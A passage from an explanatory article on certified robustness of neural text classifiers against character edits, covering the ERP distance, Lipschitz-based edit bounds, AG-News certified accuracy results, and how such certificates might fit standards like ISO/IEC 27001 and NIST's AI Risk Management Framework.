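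A network turns characters into vectors, so the researchers also needed a distance between sequences of vectors. They chose the ERP distance, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other. Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and length is the ℓ∞ norm, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

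For a convolutional text classifier, the bound is again a product, this time of the largest effect one edit can have on the character vectors, a constant for each convolution, and the size of the difference between the two classes' output weights. Dividing the lead by this product and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot flip the label. If the lead is 2.6 and the product is 1, no two edits can flip the label.

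Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their networks to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. An earlier deterministic method handled only replacements and had to run part of the network on every possible altered text, which can take tens of thousands of runs. The new method needs one run and was at least 10,000 times faster.

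Edits are closer than ℓp changes to what an attacker does to text, but the true label can still change within the radius. For example, replacing one letter turns "not guilty" into "now guilty". That edit hardly matters when sorting news by topic, but it should change the output of a classifier that identifies verdicts.

### Use outside research

Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted", and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still described certification projects as having low technology readiness. Industry has shown some interest. Massena, for example, is affiliated with the French railway company SNCF as well as a research institute.

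Cullen and colleagues discuss two existing frameworks that certificates would have to fit into, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the US standards institute NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They say both treat managing AI systems as continuous monitoring of many risks, so a radius for one kind of attack could be only one part of the assessment. They suggest that a small organization might satisfy its auditors by recording its certificates, while a larger one would have to decide how a radius affects its other checks.

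To make the software fit for such use, they recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open library for differential privacy whose developers check both code and proofs before accepting contributions. A shared library like this would also let practitioners compare certification methods on the same hardware and data.
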